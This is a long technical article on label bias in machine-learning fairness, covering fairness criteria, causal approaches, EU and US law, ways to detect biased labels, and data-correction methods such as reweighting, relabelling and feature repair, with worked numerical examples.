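Under equalized odds, selection rates differ by $(T-F)(p_A - p_B)$, as shown earlier. Since $T$ and $F$ both lie between 0 and 1, this gap cannot exceed the gap in recorded base rates, which are the true base rates if the records are accurate. A perfect predictor has $T=1$ and $F=0$ in both groups, so it satisfies the criterion. The "what you see is what you get" assumption therefore supports equalized odds.

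Either worldview does harm when it is wrong. Suppose the true base rates are 0.5 and 0.32, and an engineer imposes demographic parity. Yeom and Tschantz prove that the model's accuracy, averaged over the two groups, can then be at most one minus half the gap, or 91%, however good its features are. Now suppose both groups have a true base rate of 0.5, but managers have mislabelled half of group B's successes as failures. A model that reproduced those labels exactly would satisfy equalized odds as measured on the records, but it would accept 50% of group A and only 25% of group B.

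The argument's weak point is that it assumes a perfect predictor. Real features leave some uncertainty, so even the most accurate rule available can fail the criterion that the worldview is supposed to support. In the version of the worked example with unequal base rates, the Bayes optimal classifier violates equalized odds even though the records are accurate. It also amplifies disparity, because its selection rates differ by 30 percentage points while the true success rates differ by only 18.

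The same thing can happen when the groups are equal. Suppose a quarter of group B had strong records and a 95% chance of success, while the rest had a 35% chance. Half the group would still succeed, as in group A, but the most accurate rule would accept only 25% of group B. Yeom and Tschantz acknowledge that perfect prediction is rare and treat their criterion as a diagnostic. A model that fails it should prompt an investigation, which may show that the engineer needs better features.

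A model can also pass this test and still make terrible decisions. Yeom and Tschantz give the example of a model that is always right about one group and always wrong about the other. If half of each group would succeed, the model accepts half of each, so it satisfies demographic parity and doesn't amplify any disparity. In the worked example, such a model would accept exactly the 500 people in group B who would fail.

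Yeom and Tschantz also think that neither worldview is likely to hold in practice. They propose a scale between the two, where $\alpha$ is the fraction of the recorded gap that is real. The model's selection rates may then differ by at most $\alpha$ times the recorded gap. With a recorded gap of 25 points and $\alpha = 0.4$, the limit is 10 points. Setting $\alpha$ too low restricts accuracy, while too high a value leaves room for amplification. They want people to choose $\alpha$ through social research and public dialogue, so the scale makes the disagreement easier to state but doesn't resolve it. Because $\alpha$ cannot exceed 1, the scale doesn't cover cases where the real gap is larger than the recorded one.

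### Fair and unfair causal paths

A single number measures the gap between groups without separating its causes, which may include schooling and a prejudiced manager. Causal diagrams separate them by using an arrow to link each cause to its effect. One path might run from group to schooling to job performance, and another from group straight to the manager's rating. Jones and Glocker suggest that a domain expert decide which paths are fair, and that the model keep only the information carried by the fair paths. The fairest model is then the one that would perform best on a dataset without the unfair paths, even if no such dataset exists.

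This gives a way to construct the desired distribution, and it applies whether the records or the world are at fault. Jones and Glocker illustrate it with three medical cases:

- Hospitals in different places refer patients for ultrasound at different stages of a disease, so the disease looks different in their scans.
- Unequal access to healthcare makes a disease more common in one racial group.
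- A language model extracts labels from radiology reports and does so less accurately in some languages than in others.

They call a distribution unbiased if the features that reveal a patient's group do not help predict the label once we know the features that the disease causes in the image.

In the second case, the unfair cause of a difference between groups is not always a good reason to discard the information. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20% of group A and 40% of group B have a disease, and that a faint mark appears on the scans of 60% of ill patients and 30% of healthy ones. Among patients with the mark, 33% are ill in group A and 57% in group B, so the most accurate classifier would diagnose the disease from the mark only in group B. If we remove the path from group to disease and set the rate at 30% for everyone, 46% of patients with the mark are ill, and the classifier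 would diagnose nobody from the mark alone. That may be right for a hospital whose patients have equal access to care. Where the inequality persists, the classifier would miss real cases in group B, which has already suffered from that inequality.

Hiring raises the opposite problem. Suppose an employer marks the path through schooling as unfair, so that half of group B have strong records in the hypothetical dataset. The chance of success for each kind of record does not change, so the best rule is still to accept strong records. This rule accepts the same 200 actual applicants as before, because the 300 who would have had strong records after better schooling still have weak ones. To help them, the employer would have to guess who they are, accept people who are less likely to succeed today, or offer training, and specifying the desired distribution does not determine which of these to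 do.

A more common objection is that people disagree about which paths are fair. One employer may regard the path through schooling as legitimate because schooling affects how well people do the job, while another may regard it as the injustice to correct. Jones and Glocker reply that no method escapes this problem, which they call "no fair lunch". For any training dataset, we can construct opposing causal models that fit the data equally well, and a method that suits one may be wrong for another. Training on the records as they stand in effect treats every path as fair, while imposing demographic parity treats none of them as a good reason for unequal selection rates.

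The reply works against the view that a purely statistical criterion avoids the argument, but it doesn't settle who should decide. A radiologist may know how a hospital produced its scans and labels, but has no special authority on whether a difference in health between groups is unjust. Besides a moral view, the causal approach requires a correct causal graph, which the data alone often cannot confirm.

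### Preserving or transforming bias

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell instead look to the law for an answer. They distinguish formal equality, which means treating like cases alike, from substantive equality, which also requires society to reduce the effects of past inequality. They argue that EU non-discrimination law aims for substantive equality.

Wachter and colleagues call a fairness criterion bias preserving if a classifier that predicts every recorded label correctly is certain to satisfy it, and bias transforming if such a classifier could fail it. Equal opportunity and equalized odds are bias preserving, because this classifier makes no errors in any group. Demographic parity is bias transforming, since copying the labels exactly also copies any gap in base rates between groups. Of 20 criteria from a 2018 review, they count 13 as bias preserving, though two of these qualify only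 if perfect prediction is possible without using the protected attribute.

The legal argument depends on indirect discrimination, which occurs when an apparently neutral practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage without good justification. Some of the tests European courts use to detect it resemble demographic parity. Once a claimant shows a significant gap between groups, the organisation must defend its practice as a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. An organisation that relies on equalized odds in effect uses the historical labels as its justification. Wachter and colleagues consider this legal but risky where people already know that the labels reflect unjustified inequality.

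They prefer conditional demographic parity, which requires equal selection rates among people who are alike in some chosen respect. A bank might have to lend at equal rates to Black and White applicants with similar salaries. Somebody has to choose salary as the relevant factor, and regulators and applicants can challenge that choice. The bank also needs only its own decisions to check this criterion. To check equalized odds after deployment, it would need to know whether the people it rejected would have repaid.

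Wachter and colleagues concede several limits. A bank that blindly enforced demographic parity could lend to people who can't repay because past injustice has kept their salaries low. More people in the disadvantaged group might go bankrupt as a result. Developers could also pick whichever conditioning factor makes their system look best. Where the labels are known exactly, as with biopsy results, a bias-preserving criterion is enough.

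The legal premise is less certain than the definitions. Wachter and colleagues report that the case law is moving towards substantive equality, but that neither EU law nor the courts have established that organisations have a general duty to dismantle inequality before anyone complains. Some legal scholars infer such a duty from the ban on indirect discrimination. An engineer can therefore use the distinction to see what a criterion assumes about the labels, but not to determine whether the criterion is legal.

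The name "bias transforming" is also too favorable. The category contains every criterion that a perfect copy of the labels might fail, including bad ones. For example, a rule that group A must have twice group B's selection rate would qualify. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that the category is mixed. Choosing demographic parity or its conditional form therefore requires an argument about the particular case.

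### What the law allows

Most ways of correcting bias require data on who belongs to which group, but European data protection law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnic origin and health. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the EU's AI Act, widened an exception to that restriction for detecting and correcting bias. The original exception, in Article 10(5), covered only providers of high-risk systems, meaning those who develop them or put them on the market. Its replacement, Article 4a, also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, and providers and users of other AI systems and models.

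Anyone relying on the exception must show that the use of sensitive data is strictly necessary and that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. They must also:

- limit reuse of the data and protect it with measures such as replacing names with codes;
- control and document who has access;
- keep the data from other parties;
- delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first;
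- record why they needed the data.

The National Law Review reported that in January 2026, while the change was still a proposal, the EU's data protection authorities recommended keeping the "strictly necessary" condition and clearly limiting the scope. The final text keeps the condition for everyone it covers.

The exception has applied since 27 July 2026, when the amending regulation entered into force. It supports a duty in Article 10 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to look for harmful biases in their data and to take steps to prevent and correct them. Under the amended timetable, this duty will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. Article 4a creates no duty to correct bias for the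 systems and organisations newly covered by the exception.

Permission to process group data does not include permission to treat groups differently. Someone who loses a job because of a group-specific cut-off could complain of direct discrimination. Wachter and colleagues note that EU law allows some positive action, even when a historically dominant group is treated less favourably, provided the measure is proportionate.

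American employment law is stricter on this point. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, as amended in 1991, forbids employers to adjust scores or use different cut-offs on employment-related tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. If a hiring model counts as such a test, this rules out the simplest correction for label bias in the worked example, a lower cut-off for group B. Discarding test results can also be unlawful. Yeom and Tschantz cite *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the Supreme Court ruled against an employer that threw out the results of a genuine job-related test because of a racial gap in performance.

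The 1991 amendments also wrote disparate impact, the American counterpart of indirect discrimination, into Title VII. Under this doctrine, an employer can be liable for a practice that disadvantages a group, even unintentionally, unless the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible and directed agencies to give its enforcement low priority. In June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel rejected the guidelines behind the four-fifths rule. But an executive order cannot repeal a statute, so an American employer could still be sued for leaving a gap in place, or for closing it with separate cut-offs.

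## Can the data show which bias they carry?

An engineer who knew how the managers' records went wrong could correct for it, but usually the engineer has only the records. In the worked example, they list 200 of group B's 500 strong applicants as successes, and 50 of its 500 weak ones. Managers who mislabelled half of group B's successes would produce these numbers. So would accurate managers, if strong applicants from group B really succeed only 40% of the time and weak ones 10%. The most accurate rule depends on which explanation is true:

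| Explanation | Mistakes in group B if the rule accepts strong applicants | Mistakes in group B if the rule rejects everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Managers mislabelled half the successes | 200 | 500 |
| The records are accurate | 350 | 250 |

More records from the same managers would not help, because both explanations imply the same probability for every combination of group, features and recorded label. Statisticians call this an identification problem. Solving it requires either an assumption or evidence from outside the records.

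### What the records can rule out

Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024), in *How to be fair?*, worked out which assumptions a dataset can contradict. Suppose that every group has the same true base rate $p$, and that the chance of a wrong label depends only on a person's group and true outcome. Suppose also that true successes are more likely than true failures to end up labelled as successes. Then the recorded rates in each group $g$ limit $p$:

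$$1-\frac{P(\text{failure}\mid g)}{\max_x P(\text{failure}\mid x,g)} \;\le\; p \;\le\; \frac{P(\text{success}\mid g)}{\max_x P(\text{success}\mid x,g)}.$$

The upper limit on group B's base rate follows from the records of its strong applicants. Managers recorded 40% of them as successes, so a true success in group B must have at least a 40% chance of keeping its label. Only 25% of the whole group have that label, so at most 25/40, or 62.5%, can be true successes. Together, the upper and lower limits for both groups allow any shared base rate from 37.5% to 62.5%. At every value in that range, group B's strong applicants succeed at least 60% of the time, and the best rule accepts them. Assuming equal base rates is therefore enough to determine the decision here, but nothing in the records supports that assumption over a base rate of 25% in group B, which fits them just as well.

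Some datasets contradict the assumption. In one of Favier and colleagues' examples, all the men with doctorates have positive labels and all the men with only bachelor's degrees have negative ones. Random mislabelling would have blurred this pattern, so the men's labels are probably right and their base rate is probably 45/63, or 71%. Based on their records, the women's base rate is at most 41%. Label bias of this kind therefore cannot explain the data if the two base rates are equal.

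Missing people are harder to rule out. Favier and colleagues prove that if the chance of entering the data depends only on group and outcome, there is always some pattern of missing people under which the groups' true base rates are equal. In the worked example, group B might have had 1,500 applicants, with every label correct but two-thirds of the successes missing from the data. Its strong applicants would then succeed 67% of the time, and the engineer would need to find the missing people instead of correcting labels.

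The same uncertainty arises with real records. The Dutch tax administration used a model to choose which recipients of childcare benefits to audit, and thousands of parents faced false accusations of fraud. The training data was based heavily on tips from citizens. Favier and colleagues think people may have reported non-Dutch residents more often than Dutch ones for the same conduct. A high recorded rate of fraud among non-Dutch residents could therefore reflect more fraud or more reporting.

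### Measuring the outcome again

The most direct evidence is a second measure of the outcome that the managers cannot influence. The employer could hire 50 randomly chosen strong applicants from group B and judge their success by the work they complete. About 40 would succeed if managers had mislabelled half the successes, and about 20 if the records were accurate, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The trial is expensive if the records are accurate. Its result can also be misleading, for example if managers give group B harder assignments.

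Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, had such a second measure for a commercial algorithm whose risk scores American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind scored about 200 million people a year. At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and doctors considered whether to enrol those above the 55th. The algorithm did not use race. It was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but its label was the cost of each patient's care.

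The researchers had scores, costs and medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015, and compared patients with the same score. The algorithm looked fair when judged by cost, but not when judged by health. At the median score, costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score.

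Both results can hold because Black patients' care costs $1,801 less per year than that of White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest barriers to getting care, lower trust in the health system and discrimination by doctors as possible reasons. An accurate prediction of cost therefore understated Black patients' needs. To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. Among patients who qualified automatically, the Black share rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

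They then trained three models in the same way, changing only the label, and looked at the 3% of patients with the highest scores:

| Label | Black share of the top 3% | Top 3%'s share of all costs | Top 3%'s share of active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

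Doctors' judgement corrected little of the bias. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. Using a label that combined health and cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

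This is strong evidence that cost was a biased label, but counting chronic conditions has a weakness too. Diagnoses depend on seeing a doctor, so if Black patients' illnesses go undiagnosed more often, the true gap in health was even larger. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, avoided this problem for diabetes by using an American health survey that gave participants a blood test and also asked about past diagnoses. A model trained on the diagnoses alone underestimated risk in every group, compared with a label that also used the blood tests. The underestimate was largest for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients, even though the model's inputs included race and ethnicity.

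Adding group membership to a model can even worsen disparities. In *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024) repeated the healthcare analysis on synthetic data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released. Adding race to a model that predicted cost brought the costs of Black and White patients with the same score closer together, but widened the gap in their chronic conditions. The change would have looked like an improvement to an engineer who checked only costs.

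In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) give a rule for such cases, with arrests as a stand-in for crime as their example. Under this rule, an engineer should leave out a feature if, other things being equal, it is correlated in opposite directions with the recorded label and the true outcome. Using the rule requires some knowledge of the true outcome. The method of Mhasawade and colleagues has the same limit, since it needs at least one unbiased measure to expose a biased one, and they leave open what to do without it.

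### Audits and blind relabelling

An audit experiment tests the decision-maker, so it needs no measure of the true outcome. A researcher submits pairs of files that match except for a sign of group membership, such as the name. Suppose managers approve 80% of a set of strong files under group A names but only 40% of the same files under group B names. Applicant quality cannot explain the gap. If the managers judge group A correctly and never approve a failure, we can estimate that they mislabel half of group B's successes.

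Kusner and Loftus (2020) warn in *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms* that such experiments can underestimate discrimination, because few aspects of ethnicity are as easy to change as a name. Equal treatment in an audit therefore rules out little beyond bias from the name. An audit also tests current managers, whereas their predecessors may have made the decisions in the training data. Audits suit judgements made on paper, such as scoring CVs, better than performance reviews, which assess work that a fictitious employee cannot do.

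Blind relabelling tests the old records directly by having new reviewers judge a sample of the original evidence, with names and other signs of group membership removed. Managers recorded 300 of group B's strong applicants as failures. If they mislabelled half the successes, 200 of those 300 really succeeded, and accurate reviewers would overturn two-thirds of the failure labels. If the records are accurate, the reviewers would overturn almost none.

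Asking a second manager to repeat the work without hiding the group is a weaker test, because two managers with the same prejudice will agree on the wrong labels. Even blind reviewers can make mistakes if they rely on a biased manager's notes, or if the wording reveals the group.

*Fairness On The Ground* (2021) proposes testing labellers with signal detection theory, a method from psychology, when the true answer is known for some cases. The method separately measures how well a labeller can tell successes from failures and how much evidence the labeller requires before recording a success. A manager who requires more evidence for group B needs a different correction from one who knows less about its members' work.

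### Comparing the records with population statistics

Researchers can test the assumption about base rates against figures from outside the dataset. Blum and Stangl defend assuming equal base rates in some settings by citing evidence that certain crimes are about equally common across groups with very different arrest rates. A gap in arrests for those crimes is therefore weak evidence of who commits them.

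In the worked example, a reliable outside estimate that half of group B's applicants would succeed would show that the recorded rate of 25% is too low, but not whether managers mislabelled the successes or the successes never entered the data. A count of everyone who applied could distinguish these two explanations. Mislabelling would leave group B with 1,000 applicants, 500 of them with strong records, whereas the missing successes described above would bring the total to 1,500 applicants, 900 of them with strong records.

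Such figures often describe a different population from the one in the training data. For example, two groups may be equally able in the whole population but not among those who apply for a particular job. A group average also does not show which individual labels are wrong, or whether managers were harsher on some kinds of applicant than on others.

### Searching the dataset for signs of bias

Outside evidence is often expensive or unavailable, so researchers have also looked for warning signs in the dataset itself. Ceccon and colleagues propose a "data bias profile" with three measures:

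- For under-representation, they subtract the disadvantaged group's share of the data from the advantaged group's share.
- For label bias, they train a model and calculate how often it scores a person with a positive label above a person with a negative one. They compare this frequency between the two groups. They also compare it between two mixed pairings: advantaged positives with disadvantaged negatives, and the reverse. The average of the two differences is the "separation difference".
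- For proxies, they use the score described earlier for how well the other features predict the protected attribute.

Ceccon and colleagues tested the profile by adding each bias in increasing amounts. This time the test data contained the same bias as the training data, as they would if an engineer had only one dataset. Each measure generally rose with its own bias and changed little with the others, though the separation difference barely changed on the COMPAS data.

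But the separation difference cannot solve the identification problem. In the worked example, it is 0 for the true outcomes. For the biased records it is 0.19, if the model knows each applicant's group and ties count as half. It would also be 0.19 if those records were accurate, because the table would be the same. Ceccon and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to tell biased data from accurate data on groups that really differ. They also give no threshold for how much bias is too much.

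The profile is still a useful warning, because label bias did so much harm in the relabelling experiments described earlier. The flip factor is the share of the disadvantaged group's positive labels that the researchers changed to negative, and the table gives the gap in true positive rates for five more comparisons:

| Dataset and disadvantaged group | Flip factor 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | No flips, group removed from training |
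|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income), unmarried people | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.29 |
| Crime (local crime rates), non-White | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| German (credit), aged 25 or under | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Fitzpatrick17k (skin images), dark skin | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Folktables (employment), non-White | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

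Flipping every positive label widened the gap by 0.18 or more in four of the five, while removing the group never widened it by more than 0.02. Other model types and fairness measures gave broadly similar results. This supports checking labels before collecting more data, at least when successes and failures are equally likely to be missing.

A check that relies on biased labels can misidentify which group is disadvantaged. In simulations in *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (2022), biased labels made women look like the advantaged group. A method that collects more data on whichever group seems worse off would then have helped men.

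Other methods look for individual wrong labels. Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions*, estimated how strongly each training example affects a model's predictions, because a wrong label tends to pull the model away from the pattern in the other examples. They flipped 20% of the labels in one class of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and found nearly 90% of the flipped labels. Mislabelled chest X-rays also had higher influence scores.

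*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) applies a related idea to outlines drawn on photographs of faces. As the researchers eroded more of one group's outlines, the rate of suspected errors in that group rose from 3.1% to 15.0%, while the other group's stayed near 3%. But the method becomes less sensitive once the model learns the systematic errors as if they were correct.

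These methods work best when the features nearly determine the label, as the shape of a handwritten 7 does. An applicant's file is much less informative. If managers mislabelled half of group B's successes, 200 of the 300 strong applicants they recorded as failures were actually successes. All 300 have the same features, so no calculation on the dataset can identify those 200.

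## How can the training data be corrected?

A classifier can make the right decisions even if nobody can tell which of group B's recorded failures were really successes. It only needs the share of successes among people with the same features to fall on the right side of one half. An engineer can change that share by reweighting the records (giving some more influence than others) or by changing their labels or features.

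### Weighting by the chance of being recorded

Suppose every label is correct, but the data include only a fifth of group B's successes and all of its failures. An engineer who knows this can count each recorded success in group B five times. The 80 successful strong applicants then count as 400 and the 20 successful weak ones as 100, as in the desired distribution, and a classifier trained on the weighted data accepts strong applicants again.

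Cortes, Mohri and colleagues (2008), in *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory*, give the general rule. Let $z$ be a person's features and label, and let $s = 1$ mean that the person is in the data. The weight is

$$w(z) = \frac{P(s=1)}{P(s=1 \mid z)}.$$

By Bayes' rule, this weight equals the probability of $z$ in the desired distribution divided by its probability in the observed one. On average over possible samples, any classifier's weighted error therefore equals its error on the desired distribution. Statisticians call this method importance weighting. It works only if every kind of case in the desired distribution has some chance of being recorded, so it cannot help with kinds of applicants a bank never lent to.

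The engineer also has to find out the chances. If they depend only on features, this takes no labels: among people with the same features, the engineer divides the number with a recorded outcome by the number who applied. It is harder if successes and failures go missing at different rates, but a full list of applicants can help. In the example, group B had 500 strong and 500 weak applicants. If $u$ is the weight on its successes and $v$ the weight on its failures, then

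$$80u + 100v = 500 \quad\text{and}\quad 20u + 400v = 500,$$

which gives $u = 5$ and $v = 1$. This calculation relies on the chance of going missing being the same for strong and weak applicants with the same outcome.

Estimated weights are rarely exact. Cortes and colleagues prove that, for a family of learning methods that includes kernel ridge regression, using estimated weights instead of exact ones changes the true error by at most a constant times the distance between the two sets of weights. The constant is smaller if the method penalises complicated rules more heavily.

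When the chance of approval is very small, the weighted estimate is right on average but has a high variance. Suppose a bank lends to 10 out of 1,000 people with identical files, chosen at random, so each loan gets a weight of 100. Even if 60% of the 1,000 would repay, there is about a one-in-six chance that fewer than half of the 10 borrowers do. The classifier would then reject everyone with that file.

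### Selective labels

Weights based on the files do not correct for the choices of the loan officer who picked 20 of 100 people with identical files after interviewing them. They would count each loan five times and leave the estimated repayment rate at 90%, when the true rate is 60%. The officer picked 18 of the 60 people who would repay and 2 of the 40 who would not, so the right weights are 3.3 for each repaid loan and 20 for each unpaid one. The bank cannot calculate these weights from its records, because they depend on whether the rejected applicants would have repaid.

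The bank can avoid the problem in future by making some of its decisions at random and recording the chance each applicant had. *Don't Throw It Away!* (Rateike, Majumdar and colleagues, 2022) describes this approach for university admissions. The university gives every applicant some chance of a place, divides each admitted student's contribution to the training error by that chance, and regularly retrains its model. One drawback is that the university admits some students it expects to do badly. Dividing by small chances also makes the model unstable, so the same applicant might get different decisions from successive versions.

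To reduce this instability, Rateike and colleagues also train on the features of rejected applicants, using a learned representation of the data (covered in the next section). In their experiments with real data, the decisions varied less over time than those of an earlier method and were fairer and more useful to the institution. Their method also tries to correct label bias in the grades, assuming that true potential is equally distributed across groups.

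### Weights that make labels independent of group

Engineers often don't know how likely each person was to enter the data, or how many labels are wrong. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, proposed weights that need only the dataset itself. A person in group $a$ with label $y$ gets the weight

$$W(a,y) = \frac{P(a)\,P(y)}{P(a,y)}.$$

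The numerator is the share of the data that such people would make up if group and label were independent, and the denominator is their actual share. In the records where managers mislabelled half of group B's successes, group B makes up 25% of the data and 43.75% of all labels are successes. If group and label were independent, group B's labelled successes would make up 10.9% of the records. They make up only 6.25%, so each gets a weight of 1.75.

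| Group | Recorded label | Records | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Success | 1,500 | 0.875 |
| A | Failure | 1,500 | 1.125 |
| B | Success | 250 | 1.75 |
| B | Failure | 750 | 0.75 |

Among group B's strong applicants, the 200 recorded successes now count as 350 and the 300 recorded failures as 225. Their weighted success rate is 61%, so the classifier accepts them. The rate for the group's weak applicants is 21%, so it still rejects them. In group A the weighted rates are 76% for strong applicants and 16% for weak ones, so the decisions there stay the same. The true error falls from 27.5% to 20%, the lowest possible. With these weights, the classifier would keep making the right decisions until managers mislabelled about 95% of group B's successes, compared with 37.5% without weights.

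However, the weights do not restore the desired distribution. They give both groups a base rate of 43.75%, the overall rate in the biased records, but the true rate is 50%. Kamiran and Calders deliberately keep the overall rate for organisations that have a fixed number of loans or places to give. If the features distinguished more than two kinds of applicant, the classifier would reject some who were more likely than not to succeed, because applicants would need a true chance of success of about 56% in group A and 60% in group B. The method can also fail when missing people and wrong labels occur together, as a later section shows.

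For learning methods that cannot use weights, Kamiran and Calders duplicate some records and delete others in the same proportions. One version picks the records closest to the cut-off, where they expect discrimination to have changed the most labels. They tried it on US census data with a decision tree that predicted who had a high income. The gap between the shares of men and women predicted to have a high income fell from 16.5 to 3.3 percentage points, and accuracy fell from 86.05% to 84.3%. Deleting the sex column had left the gap almost unchanged, at about 16.7 points.

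### Changing the labels

Kamiran and Calders also describe a method they call massaging, which relabels people until the recorded base rates are equal. A model trained on the records first ranks everyone by their chance of a positive label. The engineer then relabels the highest-ranked failures in group B as successes, and the same number of the lowest-ranked successes in group A as failures. The number needed in each group is

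$$M = (\text{gap in recorded base rates}) \times \frac{n_A\, n_B}{n_A + n_B},$$

where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the sizes of the groups. With a gap of 0.25 this is 187.5, which rounds up to 188.

All 188 people relabelled in group B have strong records. Group B now has 388 recorded successes among its 500 strong applicants, so a classifier accepts strong applicants from that group. The classifier's decisions improve, but the number of wrong labels rises from 250 to about 375. In group B, about 125 of the 188 new successes are real, while the other 63 are failures that managers had recorded correctly. In group A, all 188 changes replace a correct label with a wrong one.

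Massaging assumes that the groups' base rates should be equal and that discrimination mostly affected people near the cut-off. It may also carry a legal risk. Jiang and Nachum (2019) warn in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* that a court could regard changed labels or features as falsified data. They consider reweighting better in this respect because it leaves every record unchanged.

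### Changing the features

Feature repair changes the data about each person but leaves the labels alone. In *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014) replace each person's value with the value in a common distribution that has the same rank as theirs has within their group. With two groups, the common distribution lies midway between the groups' distributions. In an invented example, women's test scores have a mean of 550 and a standard deviation of 100, while men's have a mean of 400 and a standard deviation of 50. The common distribution therefore has a mean of 475 and a standard deviation of 75. A woman with 750 and a man with 500 are both two standard deviations above their group's mean, so both receive 625. An engineer worried about losing accuracy can move each score only part of the way.

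The repair is meant to stop a classifier from inferring anyone's group. Feldman and colleagues prove that if a classifier fails the four-fifths rule while selecting a share $\beta$ of the disadvantaged group, someone who saw only its decisions could guess people's groups with an average error rate, across the two groups, of at most $1/2 - \beta/8$. So if no guess based on the features can be that accurate, no classifier that uses them can fail the rule at that selection rate. But the repair treats each feature separately, so combinations of features may still reveal the group.

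Repair assumes that people with the same rank in their own groups are equally qualified. This would be true if the groups were equally able and interviewers took ten points off every score in group B. Repair would then raise group B's scores by five points and lower group A's by five, making the scores comparable again. It would not help if half of group B's strong applicants were recorded as weak, because their records would look the same as those of weak applicants. And if bad schools have left group B less prepared for the job, repair hides a real difference. The employer would also have to repair new applicants' scores, which requires knowing their group. In America, Title VII forbids adjusting scores in this way on employment-related tests.

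*Optimized Data Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention* (Calmon, Wei and colleagues, 2017) treats the choice of changes as an optimisation problem. The method alters records at random, with probabilities chosen to limit discrimination, avoid large changes to any one person's record, and keep the data useful for prediction. Someone must decide which changes count as large before the optimisation runs, because turning a missed payment into a punctual one may be harmless in one application and unacceptable in another.

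Xiao, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical*, object that such methods change too much of the data, and instead alter only the recorded group. They pick successes from group A at random and record them as members of group B until group and label are uncorrelated. In the worked example, this means changing the recorded group of 333 people, and the resulting success rates match those from Kamiran and Calders's weights. The rates match because 80% of successful applicants in each group have strong records. If successes in group B usually had different features, the altered records would teach the classifier to look for the wrong ones. In tests on ten benchmark tasks, a version that also tunes how many records are altered raised the true positive rate in disadvantaged groups by 17.5% on average.

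### Deriving the weights from a model of the bias

Jiang and Nachum derive their weights by assuming that the true labels satisfy a fairness criterion such as demographic parity, and that the people who recorded the labels tried to be accurate but were biased. Under these assumptions, the recorded labels are the closest to the true ones of all labellings with the same amount of bias. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum p \log (p/q)$, which is zero when the distributions $p$ and $q$ are the same and grows as they become more different.

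Write $y_{\text{true}}(y \mid x)$ for the true probability of label $y$ given features $x$, and $y_{\text{bias}}(y \mid x)$ for the probability in the records. Let $c(x,y)$ be a function whose average is zero when the labels satisfy the criterion. Minimising the KL divergence while holding that average at a fixed non-zero value gives

$$y_{\text{bias}}(y \mid x) \propto y_{\text{true}}(y \mid x)\, e^{-\lambda c(x,y)},$$

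where $\lambda$ is a number that depends on the amount of bias. Moving the exponential to the other side recovers the true labels:

$$y_{\text{true}}(y \mid x) \propto y_{\text{bias}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\lambda c(x,y)}.$$

The engineer can therefore use the exponential to set each example's weight. Jiang and Nachum prove that training on the biased labels with these weights is equivalent to training on the true labels, though with a somewhat different mix of features.

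For demographic parity, $c(x,1)$ depends only on the person's group and $c(x,0)$ is zero, so the bias multiplies the odds of success (successes divided by failures) by the same factor for everyone in group B. For example, removing four-fifths of the group's successes from the data divides the odds by 5 for strong and weak applicants alike. But mislabelling half of the successes as failures divides the strong applicants' odds by 6, from 4 to 0.67, and the weak applicants' odds by only 2.25, from 0.25 to 0.11. No single factor can restore both, so the KL assumption is wrong for this simple kind of label bias. The decisions can still be correct, because any factor between 1.5 and 9 raises the strong applicants' odds above 1 and keeps the weak applicants' odds below 1. Kamiran and Calders's weights multiply group B's odds by 2.33, which is within this range.

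Since the engineer does not know $\lambda$, the algorithm searches for it:

1. Train a classifier with equal weights and set $\lambda = 0$.
2. Calculate $\Delta$, group B's selection rate minus the overall selection rate.
3. Replace $\lambda$ with $\lambda - \eta\Delta$, where $\eta$ is a chosen step size.
4. Give group B's recorded successes the weight $e^\lambda/(1+e^\lambda)$ and its recorded failures $1/(1+e^\lambda)$, retrain, and return to step 2.

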